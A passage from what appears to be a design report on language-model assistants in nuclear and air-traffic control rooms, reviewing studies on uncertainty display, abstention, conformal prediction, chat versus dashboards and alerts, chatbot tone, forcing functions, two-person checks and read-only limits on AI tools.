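|---|---|---|
| Plant: "Any open fault reports on feedwater pump 2A?" | "None found. Searched the full Unit 2 register at 14:32." | "NOT CHECKED. The Unit 2 register has not responded since 13:50. Call work control." |
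| Traffic: "Does this reroute cross closed airspace between 18:00 and 21:00?" | "None crossed. Compared with all closures for 18:00–21:00, list updated 17:40." | "NOT CHECKED. The closure list did not load. Do not assume the route is clear." |

If a question covers the period to 21:00 but the closure list ends at 20:00, the screen should split the answer: "None crossed until 20:00. NOT CHECKED 20:00–21:00." An empty panel shouldn't stand for either "none" or "not checked", because people will probably read it as good news. If the register shows no faults for Pump 2A, the screen should say "None found" rather than "Pump 2A is healthy", because the pump may have a fault that nobody has reported.

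### General and specific warnings

A specific warning such as "Channel 3 has no valid signal" appears only when it applies and identifies the instrument the operator should look at, unlike a standing notice that AI can make mistakes.

There is little evidence on general notices. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in normal or bold type, or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But the average rating was 3.1 out of 5 even for texts with no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured much. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

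A larger experiment also found higher trust after people learned about a model's limits. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 UK adults, none of them chosen for medical expertise, judge an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI most. The participants had received one of five introductions:

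- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two in which it was not
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, although the lesion was the same.

People who saw the demonstration, which gave evidence that the AI was fragile, rated their trust in its predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Much of the increase may come from the examples, because the group that saw one example of each kind and no demonstration gave a rating of about 71, which wasn't significantly different from either of the others.

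Higher trust isn't necessarily worse, and average trust in every group was close to the share of predictions that were correct. Ventura and colleagues report that disclosing limitations affected how closely ratings matched the AI's performance, but only for ratings of individual cases and only on some measures. They found no sign that the match improved over the 15 cases. Participants only gave ratings, so the study doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong prediction. The demonstration also covered the tool in general rather than each answer, so participants learned that blurring can mislead the AI but not which of the 15 images were blurred.

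Warnings also lose their effect with repetition, sometimes quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students choose phone apps from a special store for three weeks. The students saw nearly five permission warnings per weekday and had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of dangerous apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose warnings changed colour, moved or otherwise varied, it fell only to 76%.

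This result is also a problem for specific warnings. The list of permissions in the box changed from app to app, and many students still missed or ignored the dangerous ones. Users could also miss or ignore a specific statement that always appears in the same grey line under the answer.

In a control room, it is better to interrupt less often than to jiggle boxes and change colours, because the NRC's guidelines favour consistent formats. When nothing is missing, the screen can show a short line such as "3 of 3 channels, current revision" in small, unobtrusive text. It can mark "2 of 3 channels" more strongly when the missing channel could change the answer.

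Designers also shouldn't leave the warning to the model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health care. About 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. One model included it in 91% of its answers, while 21 models included it in fewer than 2%. The disclaimer appeared in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers but 6% of answers to clinicians. If models treat plant staff as they treated clinicians, the people who make the decisions will see the fewest warnings.

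### Declining to answer

Abstention means the tool gives no answer because it lacks data or confidence. This prevents some errors but also withholds correct answers. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and the designer sets it to withhold the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, at least 160 of the withheld answers are correct.

| | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
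| Without abstention | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 4% |
| Shown | 800 | 788 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Withheld | 200 | 172 | 28 | 14% |

The error rate among the answers shown falls by more than half, but operators lose about six correct answers for every wrong one they avoid. If finding an answer by hand takes ten minutes, operators spend 2,000 minutes replacing the 200 withheld answers, or about 71 minutes per error avoided. That is little time to spend avoiding a wrong limit for a safety pump, but a lot to spend avoiding a wrong answer about where to find a form.

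The alternative is to show the 200 answers with a flag. If operators check every flagged answer, at two minutes each, and catch nine errors in ten, they spend 400 minutes to catch about 25 errors, or 16 minutes per error. On these numbers, flagging takes much less time per error than withholding, but only if operators do the checks. Withholding makes more sense when operators probably won't check, or when one missed error could do great harm.

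An overall abstention rate can also hide a much higher rate during plant upsets. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions come during upsets, and the assistant withholds 40 of those answers because the situations are unfamiliar. Its overall rate is still 20%, but the crew gets answers to only one in five questions when it most needs help. A plant should measure the rate during upsets separately.

Models can sometimes avoid unsupported claims while withholding almost none of the answers they could have given. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only part of each question. Without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and a small Llama model did so for 90%. Adding one sentence telling them to stay within the material cut these rates to zero and 6%. Haiku withheld none of the parts it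 could have answered, and the Llama model withheld 7%.

Some of the remaining errors were subtler. In one, the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the answer was that "the score needed is 6.5". Omitting a word like "most" can change what an operating procedure requires, so instructing the model to stay within the source doesn't replace showing the exact sentence.

The drawback is greater when the model has to judge whether a list is complete. When Min and colleagues told a Qwen model to answer "unknown" when in doubt, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. The instruction mostly made the model more cautious, without making it better at telling whether "no" or "unknown" was justified.

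A refusal is more useful when it gives a reason and a next step. "No answer: procedures A and B give different limits. Open both" gives the operator much less to search through than "I can't help with that". If a question has three parts and the software has data for two, it should answer those two and identify the third as unanswered.

### Showing several candidates

Software can show a short list of candidates instead of withholding a doubtful answer. A Korean display for abnormal plant events does this with its diagnoses. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how long the list has to be. It suits questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as which of 14 known faults caused an alarm. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) traces the modern form of the method to work published in 1999.

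The developers first collect n past cases with known causes that they didn't use to train the software. For each case, they calculate

score = 1 − the probability that the software gave to the true cause.

A high score means that the software thought the true cause unlikely. The developers then choose α, the share of cases in which they can tolerate a list without the true cause. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

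k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q. For a new alarm, the software lists every cause for which 1 − probability is no greater than q. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones,

P(the list contains the true cause) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the developers have 199 past cases and choose α = 0.05. Then k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so q is the 190th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the software lists every cause with a probability of at least 8%. For a new alarm, it might assign 55% to a leak, 30% to a faulty sensor, 10% to a stuck valve and 5% to a pump fault. The operator would see the first three.

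The guarantee works because the new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 positions among the old ones. It holds even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities usually make the lists longer. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) tested the method on multiple-choice questions and found that average error rates stayed within the chosen limit. Lists were shorter for better models and longer under stricter limits. Giving the software more context can also shorten the lists. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) aimed for 95% coverage on decisions by scientific AI agents and found that a model that also saw the current state of the work produced shorter lists than one that saw only the question.

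How much a list of possible answers helps depends on how well the operator can pick out the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users. The expert recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, however long the list is. The guesser picks at random, and so is right at most a third of the time when there are three candidates. An operator with time to check other instruments is closer to the expert, but a controller with seconds to act may be closer to the guesser.

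The guarantee can fail when an unusual event doesn't resemble the past cases, for instance because the plant has replaced a pump or a storm has disrupted traffic in a way that the records don't include. It can also fail when the true cause is missing from the list of 14 faults, because then no threshold can include it.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases. With 1,000 cases and a 95% guarantee, the list may miss the true cause in 50. If ten of the cases are emergencies, all ten could be among those 50. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a milder form of this in tests on images. All the methods it compared included the correct answer 90% of the time overall, but they differed in how often they did so when the model was unreliable.

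Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each fault, so that good results on common faults don't hide failures on rare ones. But a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 past cases of each fault. With fewer, the formula can't set a usable threshold, and the software has to include that fault in every list. Few plants have 19 real examples of a serious fault. A simulator can supply them, but the guarantee then applies only to events that resemble the simulated ones.

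The screen should therefore show these limits next to the candidates, for example "Covers 14 known faults. Tested on simulator cases only." Software could also compare each new event with the past cases, as the reliability score in Ventura and colleagues' experiment compared each image with the AI's training data. If the software finds no similar case, the screen should remove the 95% figure and show "Unlike any tested case".

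## Chat, dashboard or alert

An operator can get the same information from a chat answer, a dashboard or an alert, but each format requires different work. With chat, the operator has to suspect that something is worth asking about, phrase a question and read one answer at a time. Comparing six pumps may take several questions, and the operator has to remember the first answer or scroll back to it while reading the last.

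A dashboard keeps many values in view. The operator can compare them at a glance and may notice a change without looking for it, but has to know which panel matters and what it shows. An alert can reach an operator who doesn't suspect a problem, but its designers have to decide in advance what should trigger it. Every false alert also interrupts other work and gives the operator a reason to ignore the next one.

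### Factory managers with chat or a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared chat with a dashboard in a simulated factory. The researchers recruited 134 managers online, most of them responsible for operations or production. Sixty-four used a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could fetch machine signals, alarms and maintenance records, and the other 70 used a dashboard with the same data.

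The managers first had to find the day in May when the factory used the most energy. Next, they chose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a runner-up. Finally, they assigned a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines from different families, which meant weighing 16 kinds of information. The table gives averages from the study's statistical model. An accuracy of 1 means the best answer under the researchers' scoring rules, and poorer choices earned partial credit.

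| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 s | 118 s |
| Choose two machines | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 s | 181 s |
| Assign three crews | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 s | 339 s |

Chat was faster and more accurate than the dashboard on the easiest task. Its advantage in accuracy was about 11 percentage points smaller on the hardest task. On the two harder tasks, none of the differences was statistically reliable, so the study doesn't show that the dashboard was better for hard tasks.

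Chat also lowered workload, which the managers rated after each task on a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. The paper's estimates show that this advantage was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest but still statistically significant, although the discussion says it disappeared. The discussion also calls the accuracy gap on the easiest task non-significant, although its 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 13.4 points excludes zero.

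Figliè and colleagues think chat saved people from having to navigate the dashboard, which helped most when a task needed only one answer. They suggest that harder tasks required comparing many values, which the dashboard kept in view. This is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, from easy to hard. Dashboard users had time to learn the layout before the third task, and this alone could have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces.

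Some of chat's speed may come from the experiment's written questions, which users could paste into the chat. An operator facing a strange reading would have no such text. Of the 64 chat users, 29 pasted at least part of a task's text, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than those who didn't.

The simulated factory also had no emergencies. The researchers froze the data at one moment, so no reading changed while people worked, and the managers had three to ten minutes per task. In a control room, a chat answer can go out of date while the operator is reading it. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one would probably do better on the crew assignment. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers concede that other answers to the harder tasks may have been reasonable.

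Although the managers who used chat had a lower workload, they were about as willing as dashboard users to make a decision based solely on what the tool told them. They were more willing than dashboard users to rely on the results after checking them with another analytical tool. These answers reflect what the managers said they would do, and the study didn't measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer.

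### When chat explains a wrong prediction

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured this by having 306 people, most without any background in machine learning, judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also explore explanations of it on a dashboard, and a third could ask a GPT-4 chatbot about those explanations. Two more groups used scripted chats.

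*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked 20 of the software's verdicts, six of which were wrong. They worked with no explanations, with explanations on a dashboard, or with explanations from a chatbot based on Llama 3.1.

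| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI in the end | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong at first, AI right: switched to the right answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right at first, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answer correct, loans | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Final answer correct, drones | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The first three rows appear only once because both papers report identical figures. The standard deviations match too, as do the test statistics for all five measures the papers share, even accuracy, where the averages differ. Two experiments with different people, tasks and numbers of groups would almost never match this closely by chance, and Nguyen and colleagues don't cite the loan study. Until they explain the match, the drone study shouldn't count as independent evidence that chat increases over-reliance.

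In the loan study, explanations made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the dashboard stuck with their own right answers about half as often as people who saw no explanation. Chatbot users did so only about one time in nine. They also had a poorer grasp of which facts had influenced the prediction, which the chatbot was meant to explain. These shares are rough because each person saw only about three wrong predictions, but the difference between the chatbot and the dashboard was statistically significant.

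The chatbot group was also slower, spending 62 minutes on the study compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Waiting may explain part of the difference, because the chatbot needed an average of 13 calls to GPT-4 per application. Discussing a decision with a chatbot also takes much longer than finding one number, which can be quick.

The dashboard in the loan study explained the AI's own prediction, so it gave people no independent evidence about the applicant. A control room display of pressures, levels and flows shows instrument readings, which can conflict with the AI's output. The loan study is therefore a reason for caution about AI explanations, in chat or on a screen, but it provides little evidence about displays of measured values.

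### Pilots with alerts or a language model

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 volunteer pilots in a flight simulator. The sample had a larger share of private pilots and a smaller share of airline pilots than the US pilot population. One group had LISA, an experimental system that shows and speaks short alerts without being asked. The other group, of 11 pilots, could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, by voice or text. The model could search aircraft manuals, flying videos and runway information.

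In both test flights, a fully loaded single-engine plane took off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, at 39 °C. Hot, thin air reduces lift and engine power, so the plane could barely climb. The researchers modelled the flights on real accidents.

On the first flight, the engine was weak from the start, and the right decision was not to take off. The only sign was the engine speed, which reached 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of the pilots with alerts avoided this.

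On the second flight, the plane had no faults, but the wind favoured a runway that led towards a closed canyon. The plane's handbook also required a different flap setting from the one most pilots learn in training aircraft. Pilots had two attempts. All the pilots with alerts climbed safely over the mountains, compared with 36% of those with the language model.

These results don't separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its content. LISA received live flight data, including speed and engine revolutions. The language model didn't, so it could warn about the weak engine only if a pilot mentioned the reading. LISA also compared the flight with reports of past accidents. The paper says that both systems had the same documents, but its description of the language model's library doesn't mention accident reports. To test the format alone, researchers would have to give both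 groups the same data and advice, and vary only whether the advice appeared without a request.

On the second flight, nine of the 11 pilots with the language model never consulted it, so the comparison was mostly between alerts and no help. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration after the first flight. The two who did consult it got the wrong flap setting, which contributed to crashes. The handbook was among the model's documents, so quoting the relevant sentence beside the answer might have exposed the error. A newer model would probably make this mistake less often, but it still couldn't help pilots who didn't consult it.

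The format seems to matter for problems that the pilot hasn't noticed. A pilot who thinks the engine is fine has no reason to ask a chat assistant about it. An alert can warn the pilot without being asked, though the pilot can still reject it. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then blamed the system for not preventing the accidents.

The experiment tested the alerts under favorable conditions. Both flights were dangerous, so a warning was always justified, and the experiment could not measure how often LISA would give a false one on an ordinary flight. The accidents were also the kind LISA's designers had in mind. Evaluating alerts for a control room also requires evidence from hundreds of uneventful hours.

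### A display, a chat and ordinary alarms

Together, these experiments suggest dividing the work among three parts of the interface. This is a reasonable starting point for a design, but no study has tested the combination with reactor operators or air traffic controllers.

| Part | Job | If the language model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Display of measured values | Keeps readings and trends in view | No change |
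| Alarms from ordinary software | Warn of readings outside their limits | No change |
| Chat | Finds documents and explains readings | The operator searches by hand |

Suppose the level in a steam generator falls. An alarm sounds when the reading crosses a fixed limit, whether or not the language model is working. The display shows three level channels falling together. When the operator asks the chat what could cause this, it opens the alarm procedure at the right page and highlights the two flow readings that would distinguish a leak from a pump fault. If the chat wrongly attributes the drop to a faulty sensor, the operator can already see all three channels falling, which is evidence against that answer.

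This may help operators who, like Skitka's students, would otherwise follow a wrong instruction without looking at the gauges. For a traffic manager, the permanent display would be the map of traffic and weather, and the chat could highlight the flights that a reroute affects.

The language model shouldn't be able to silence an alarm, change the limit that triggers it or cover it with a chat window. Operators also shouldn't take a lack of warnings from the model to mean that all is well. Unlike a conventional alarm, LISA combined several readings with the circumstances of the flight. Arnold and colleagues argue that separate alarms for each system can overwhelm a crew when several things fail at once. A plant could add alerts for dangerous combinations of readings, using rules that engineers have tested. The language model could then explain an alert but not decide whether it appears.

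A permanent display can mislead people too. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had five people with healthcare backgrounds examine heart disease predictions using both a dashboard and a chatbot. The participants had to name the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed the two rankings side by side. With the chatbot, four of the five answered correctly. Five people is a very small sample, but a control room operator could plausibly make a similar mistake by reading the plant-wide value instead of the one for a single pump.

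### Does a second display add workload?

Operators already watch many screens, and a chat window gives them one more to read and reconcile with the rest. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with a dashboard, but they warn that coordinating the two may take extra effort, and they didn't test a combination. They found that chat lowers workload, but the people in that test had only the chat, so the finding doesn't show that adding chat to a dashboard would also lower workload.

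Control rooms, however, already display the measured values and alarms. The proposal adds a chat, which a busy operator can leave closed. It would add a second full display only if designers built a separate dashboard for the AI, which they should avoid.

The time lost also depends on how far the chat answer is from the reading it mentions. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to find that reading. At 25 questions a day, the searching takes about four minutes, which hardly matters. But six questions during the first five minutes of a plant upset would take a minute when the crew can least spare it. If the chat highlights the reading on the existing display and the operator finds it in two seconds, the same six searches take 12 seconds.

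Evidence from professional pilots is mildly encouraging. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pilots to decide where to land when a flight couldn't reach its destination. One version of the support system appeared only in an emergency and recommended up to three airports. Another was visible throughout the flight and marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, without recommending any. The pilots made some decisions with both kinds of help and others with a basic system without AI.

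The permanent display helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they accepted it better than recommendations alone. They also made faster decisions when it was combined with recommendations. So extra information doesn't have to slow people down, perhaps because they already know the situation when they need to decide. But the permanent display and the recommendations used the same map and table, so the pilots didn't have to reconcile two screens. There was also no language model involved.

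Users also seem to like having both formats. All three people interviewed in Barbu and colleagues' study wanted chat and dashboard in one tool, although they disagreed about which should contain the other. They stated this preference after a short trial, and it is not evidence about workload on a night shift. A plant should therefore measure how long crews take to notice an unrelated alarm with the chat open and with it closed. If they take longer with the chat open, the chat needs to be smaller, or unavailable during upsets.

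### Human-like wording

Designers must also choose a chat tool's tone, and they may be tempted to give it a name and a friendly manner. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested how tone affects trust in a study of 115 people with an average age of about 21. In one half of the experiment, the researchers instructed a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. The conversations were about biology, US history, lifestyle or relationships.

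Trust was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale at the highest level of warmth than at the lowest. The difference for competence was about 2.3 points. It is encouraging that people responded mainly to how capable the chatbot seemed, but a friendly manner also raised trust without making the answers better. The study collected only ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would follow more wrong advice from a friendly chatbot.

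In a larger experiment, tone made no difference to trust. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 Dutch adults a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a building on fire, with the chatbot using either human-like or machine-like language. Participants didn't use the chatbot. They rated the human-like version only slightly more human (3.1 compared with 2.9 out of 5), so a stronger difference in tone might have had an effect.

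People remembered slightly more from the machine-like version, averaging 5.4 out of 7 on questions about the video and instructions, compared with 5.2 for the other version. The machine-like version used fewer words, which may explain the difference. Shorter text also suits operators, who have little time to read pleasantries.

Reviews of other research don't settle how human-like wording affects users. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites work in which first-person and emotional wording made a language model's answers seem more credible and less risky, but made users angrier when the system fell short. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two studies in which human-like or trust-related descriptions of AI products had no overall effect on people's judgements. Those two studies concern how people describe AI, for instance in a training manual, rather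 than how a chatbot words its answers.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with the AI less often when it expressed doubt in the first person, so a complete ban on "I" would go beyond the evidence. Short, neutral wording is still the safer default for a control room, because a friendly tone can raise trust even when the AI is no more accurate.

A chatbot that talks like a colleague can also obscure which software produced a result. One of Barbu and colleagues' five participants thought the language model had made the heart disease prediction, which came from a separate program. An operator who makes the same mistake may judge a diagnosis by how well the chat explains it. A label such as "Diagnosis: pump monitoring software. Explanation: language model" would help prevent this, as would naming the chat tool after its function, such as "Procedure search", instead of giving it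 a person's name.

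## Checks between advice and action

Even with the right readings on the screen, an operator can act on a language model's advice without looking at them. A designer can make this harder by adding a step between the advice and the action. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions when they make people think at the moment of decision. An operator might have to:

- record a judgement before seeing the advice
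- ask for the advice, which stays hidden until then
- wait a set time for it
- give a reason for accepting or rejecting it.

A plant can also require a second person to check the advice independently. All of these steps take time, and the evidence that they work is mixed.

### What forced thinking achieves

In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Results for these three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines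 them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than those who had no AI. It did not significantly change overall accuracy, so if it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the tool was wrong more than about 21% of the time. This is a rough estimate from laypeople's choices about food, but it is a reason not to put a forcing step in front of every answer from a tool that is right 98% of the time.

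People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted their version of the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what staff prefer.

Requiring a reason worked better in a test with a language model. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a proposal for a data analysis and gave each student eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four had deliberate flaws, such as citing an invented theory. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write why. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. The group giving reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%, but that difference could be due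 to chance.

These averages give a rise in sensitivity from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the students didn't just become more suspicious. The same measure changed little when software coloured every word. All the students saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but those who gave no reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

The written reasons were often poor. Many students who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote something like "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary". Having to write something may have slowed them down enough to help, even when they wrote nothing useful. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time per suggestion was 37 seconds with written reasons and 15 seconds without. A controller with converging aircraft usually can't spare the extra 22 seconds, though an engineer can.

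Other experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some answered both, and the rest answered neither. The assumption questions led to significantly less over-reliance than the what-if questions, but not significantly less than no questions, although the paper concludes that they reduced over-reliance most effectively. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered only those accepted the most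 faulty work.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment (n = 373) on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing designs helped more among people who do enjoy it, but a plant can't select the operators for each shift by that trait.

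None of these people were licensed operators. An operator asked to record a diagnosis first can base it on instruments and training, while many of the people choosing meals could only guess. This makes recording a judgement first the most promising of the four steps for a control room. That conclusion also fits the trial in which doctors improved their plans for a patient with chest pain after proposing one of their own. Hiding advice until the operator asks for it protects less, because a chat tool already gives advice only when asked. Operators can also leave hidden advice unread, as nine of 11 pilots did on their second simulated flight.

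### Second checks when both people have read the same answer

Nuclear plants and air traffic control use two-person checks that long predate language models. In a nuclear plant, a supervisor gives an instruction, the operator repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. For important equipment, an operator may wait to act until a second qualified person is watching. In independent verification, the second person checks the equipment separately afterwards. In air traffic control, pilots read back instructions such as altitudes and headings, and the controller listens for mistakes.

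| Practice | Good at catching | Can miss when an AI answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating back in the plant | A misheard valve number | A wrong number that both people heard correctly |
| Second person watching | A hand on the wrong switch | The right switch, operated for a wrong reason |
| Independent verification | A valve left in the wrong position | A wrong required position, if both people took it from the AI |
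| Pilot readback | A misheard heading | A wrong heading that the pilot repeats perfectly |

Suppose an assistant misreads a procedure and gives the position of valve 12 as closed when it should be open. One operator closes the valve and signs. A colleague checks it against a checklist made from the same answer, finds it closed and also signs, so both signatures depend on the assistant's error.

Suppose two people, each working from the procedure, would each miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one error in 100 gets past both. If they both start from the AI's answer instead, and the first person still misses one error in ten but the second misses six in ten of those, six errors in 100 get past both.

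The pilot is usually in a better position to catch a mistake, because the pilot has heard the heading but not read the AI's explanation. The pilot may see terrain, weather or another aircraft that makes the instruction look wrong, and can refuse it. But readback mainly checks that the instruction was heard correctly, and a pilot often can't see the traffic that makes the heading unsafe. Two controllers who share a screen and have both read the advice are more like the two operators at the valve.

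To keep the second check independent, the software should show the second person the question and the procedure, but not the AI's answer or the first operator's. After that person enters the required position of valve 12, the software compares it with both answers. This takes longer than reading an answer and agreeing with it, so the plant should use it only for actions where a mistake could do serious harm.

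### Limits on what the tool can do

Some safeguards don't depend on anyone's attention. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper from Norway's Halden project on people and technology in nuclear plants, starts from the control loop and examines what each kind of software can affect. If engineers confine a component to known inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use, and separate safety systems can limit the harm if it fails. Bye's example is a machine-learning program that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry.

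A language model is harder to confine because it can write almost anything. Bye contrasts the 94% correct answers that AI engineers talk about with nuclear process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. Even a much better model would be far from that failure rate, and testing can't easily show that a model has reached it. The safety case therefore has to depend on the surrounding equipment and people. Bye concludes that any AI in the control loop or the safety systems needs people to supervise it and stay in charge.

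Three limits do most of this work:

- **Read-only access.** The assistant can fetch readings and documents but can't change them. This has to include procedures and work orders, because a wrong edit to a work order can reach the plant a week later through a maintenance crew.
- **No link to the controls.** A software setting can be wrong, so a plant can use one-way hardware that sends data out of the control system and lets nothing back in.
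- **A separate step to act.** The operator leaves the chat, opens the procedure and uses the ordinary control. The chat has no "Apply" button.

With all three in place, a wrong answer can reach the plant only through a person. But the tool's role in the organisation can change while its software stays the same. Bye notes that a tool for searching past events raises few regulatory concerns while engineers use it offline. If someone connects it to a system that advises the control room during operation, the plant should treat it like any other advisory system inside the control loop. The operating-experience searches that many plants now have could take on this role if a shift crew starts consulting them during an upset.

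The separate step can also be physical. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that move, stiffen or hide according to the state of the equipment. For example, the button that connects a generator to the grid would become easier to press as the two synchronized. Operators would feel the warning as they pressed the button, so they would be unlikely to miss it. But this is a design concept with early prototypes, and nobody has shown that it prevents errors. In a control room, tested instruments rather than a language model would have to set the resistance, and a jammed button would be a new hazard.

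### Warnings that adapt to the user

A fixed check treats a careful operator and a careless one alike. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that tries to respond to the difference. It keeps two estimates between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated reliability of the AI.

If estimated trust exceeds estimated reliability by more than a small threshold, the screen displays a warning to verify the output. If trust is below reliability by more than the same threshold, it displays a message that the AI generally performs well. In one session, estimated trust was 0.88 and estimated reliability had dropped to 0.49, a gap of 0.38, far above the threshold of 0.06.

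Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The system wasn't yet automatic, so hidden observers judged the AI's reliability and could insert errors into its answers or prompt it to correct them. The estimate of trust came mainly from whether the person accepted each answer. A control room needs to distinguish someone who accepts an answer after checking it carefully from someone who accepts it unread, but both look the same under this measure.

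The results show that the idea is hard to apply. At the intended thresholds, the gap triggered a response on 103 of 144 steps (72%), which is far too often for a warning that should stand out. When the warning to verify appeared without a further prompt to the AI, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold because the risk was highest, but they triggered the fewest responses.

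The system's starting point was worse, because it took its first estimate of reliability, 0.925, from the model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants began with an estimated trust of 0.54 to 0.75, so the system diagnosed too little trust at the start of all 15 sessions, before the AI had answered anything. A control room tool with this flaw would encourage new users to rely on it more when they had good reason to be cautious. The study was meant to find such design faults. For now, a plant would do better to adapt checks to things it can measure directly, such as a missing sensor or the harm that a wrong action could do.

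### Taking over from a boat

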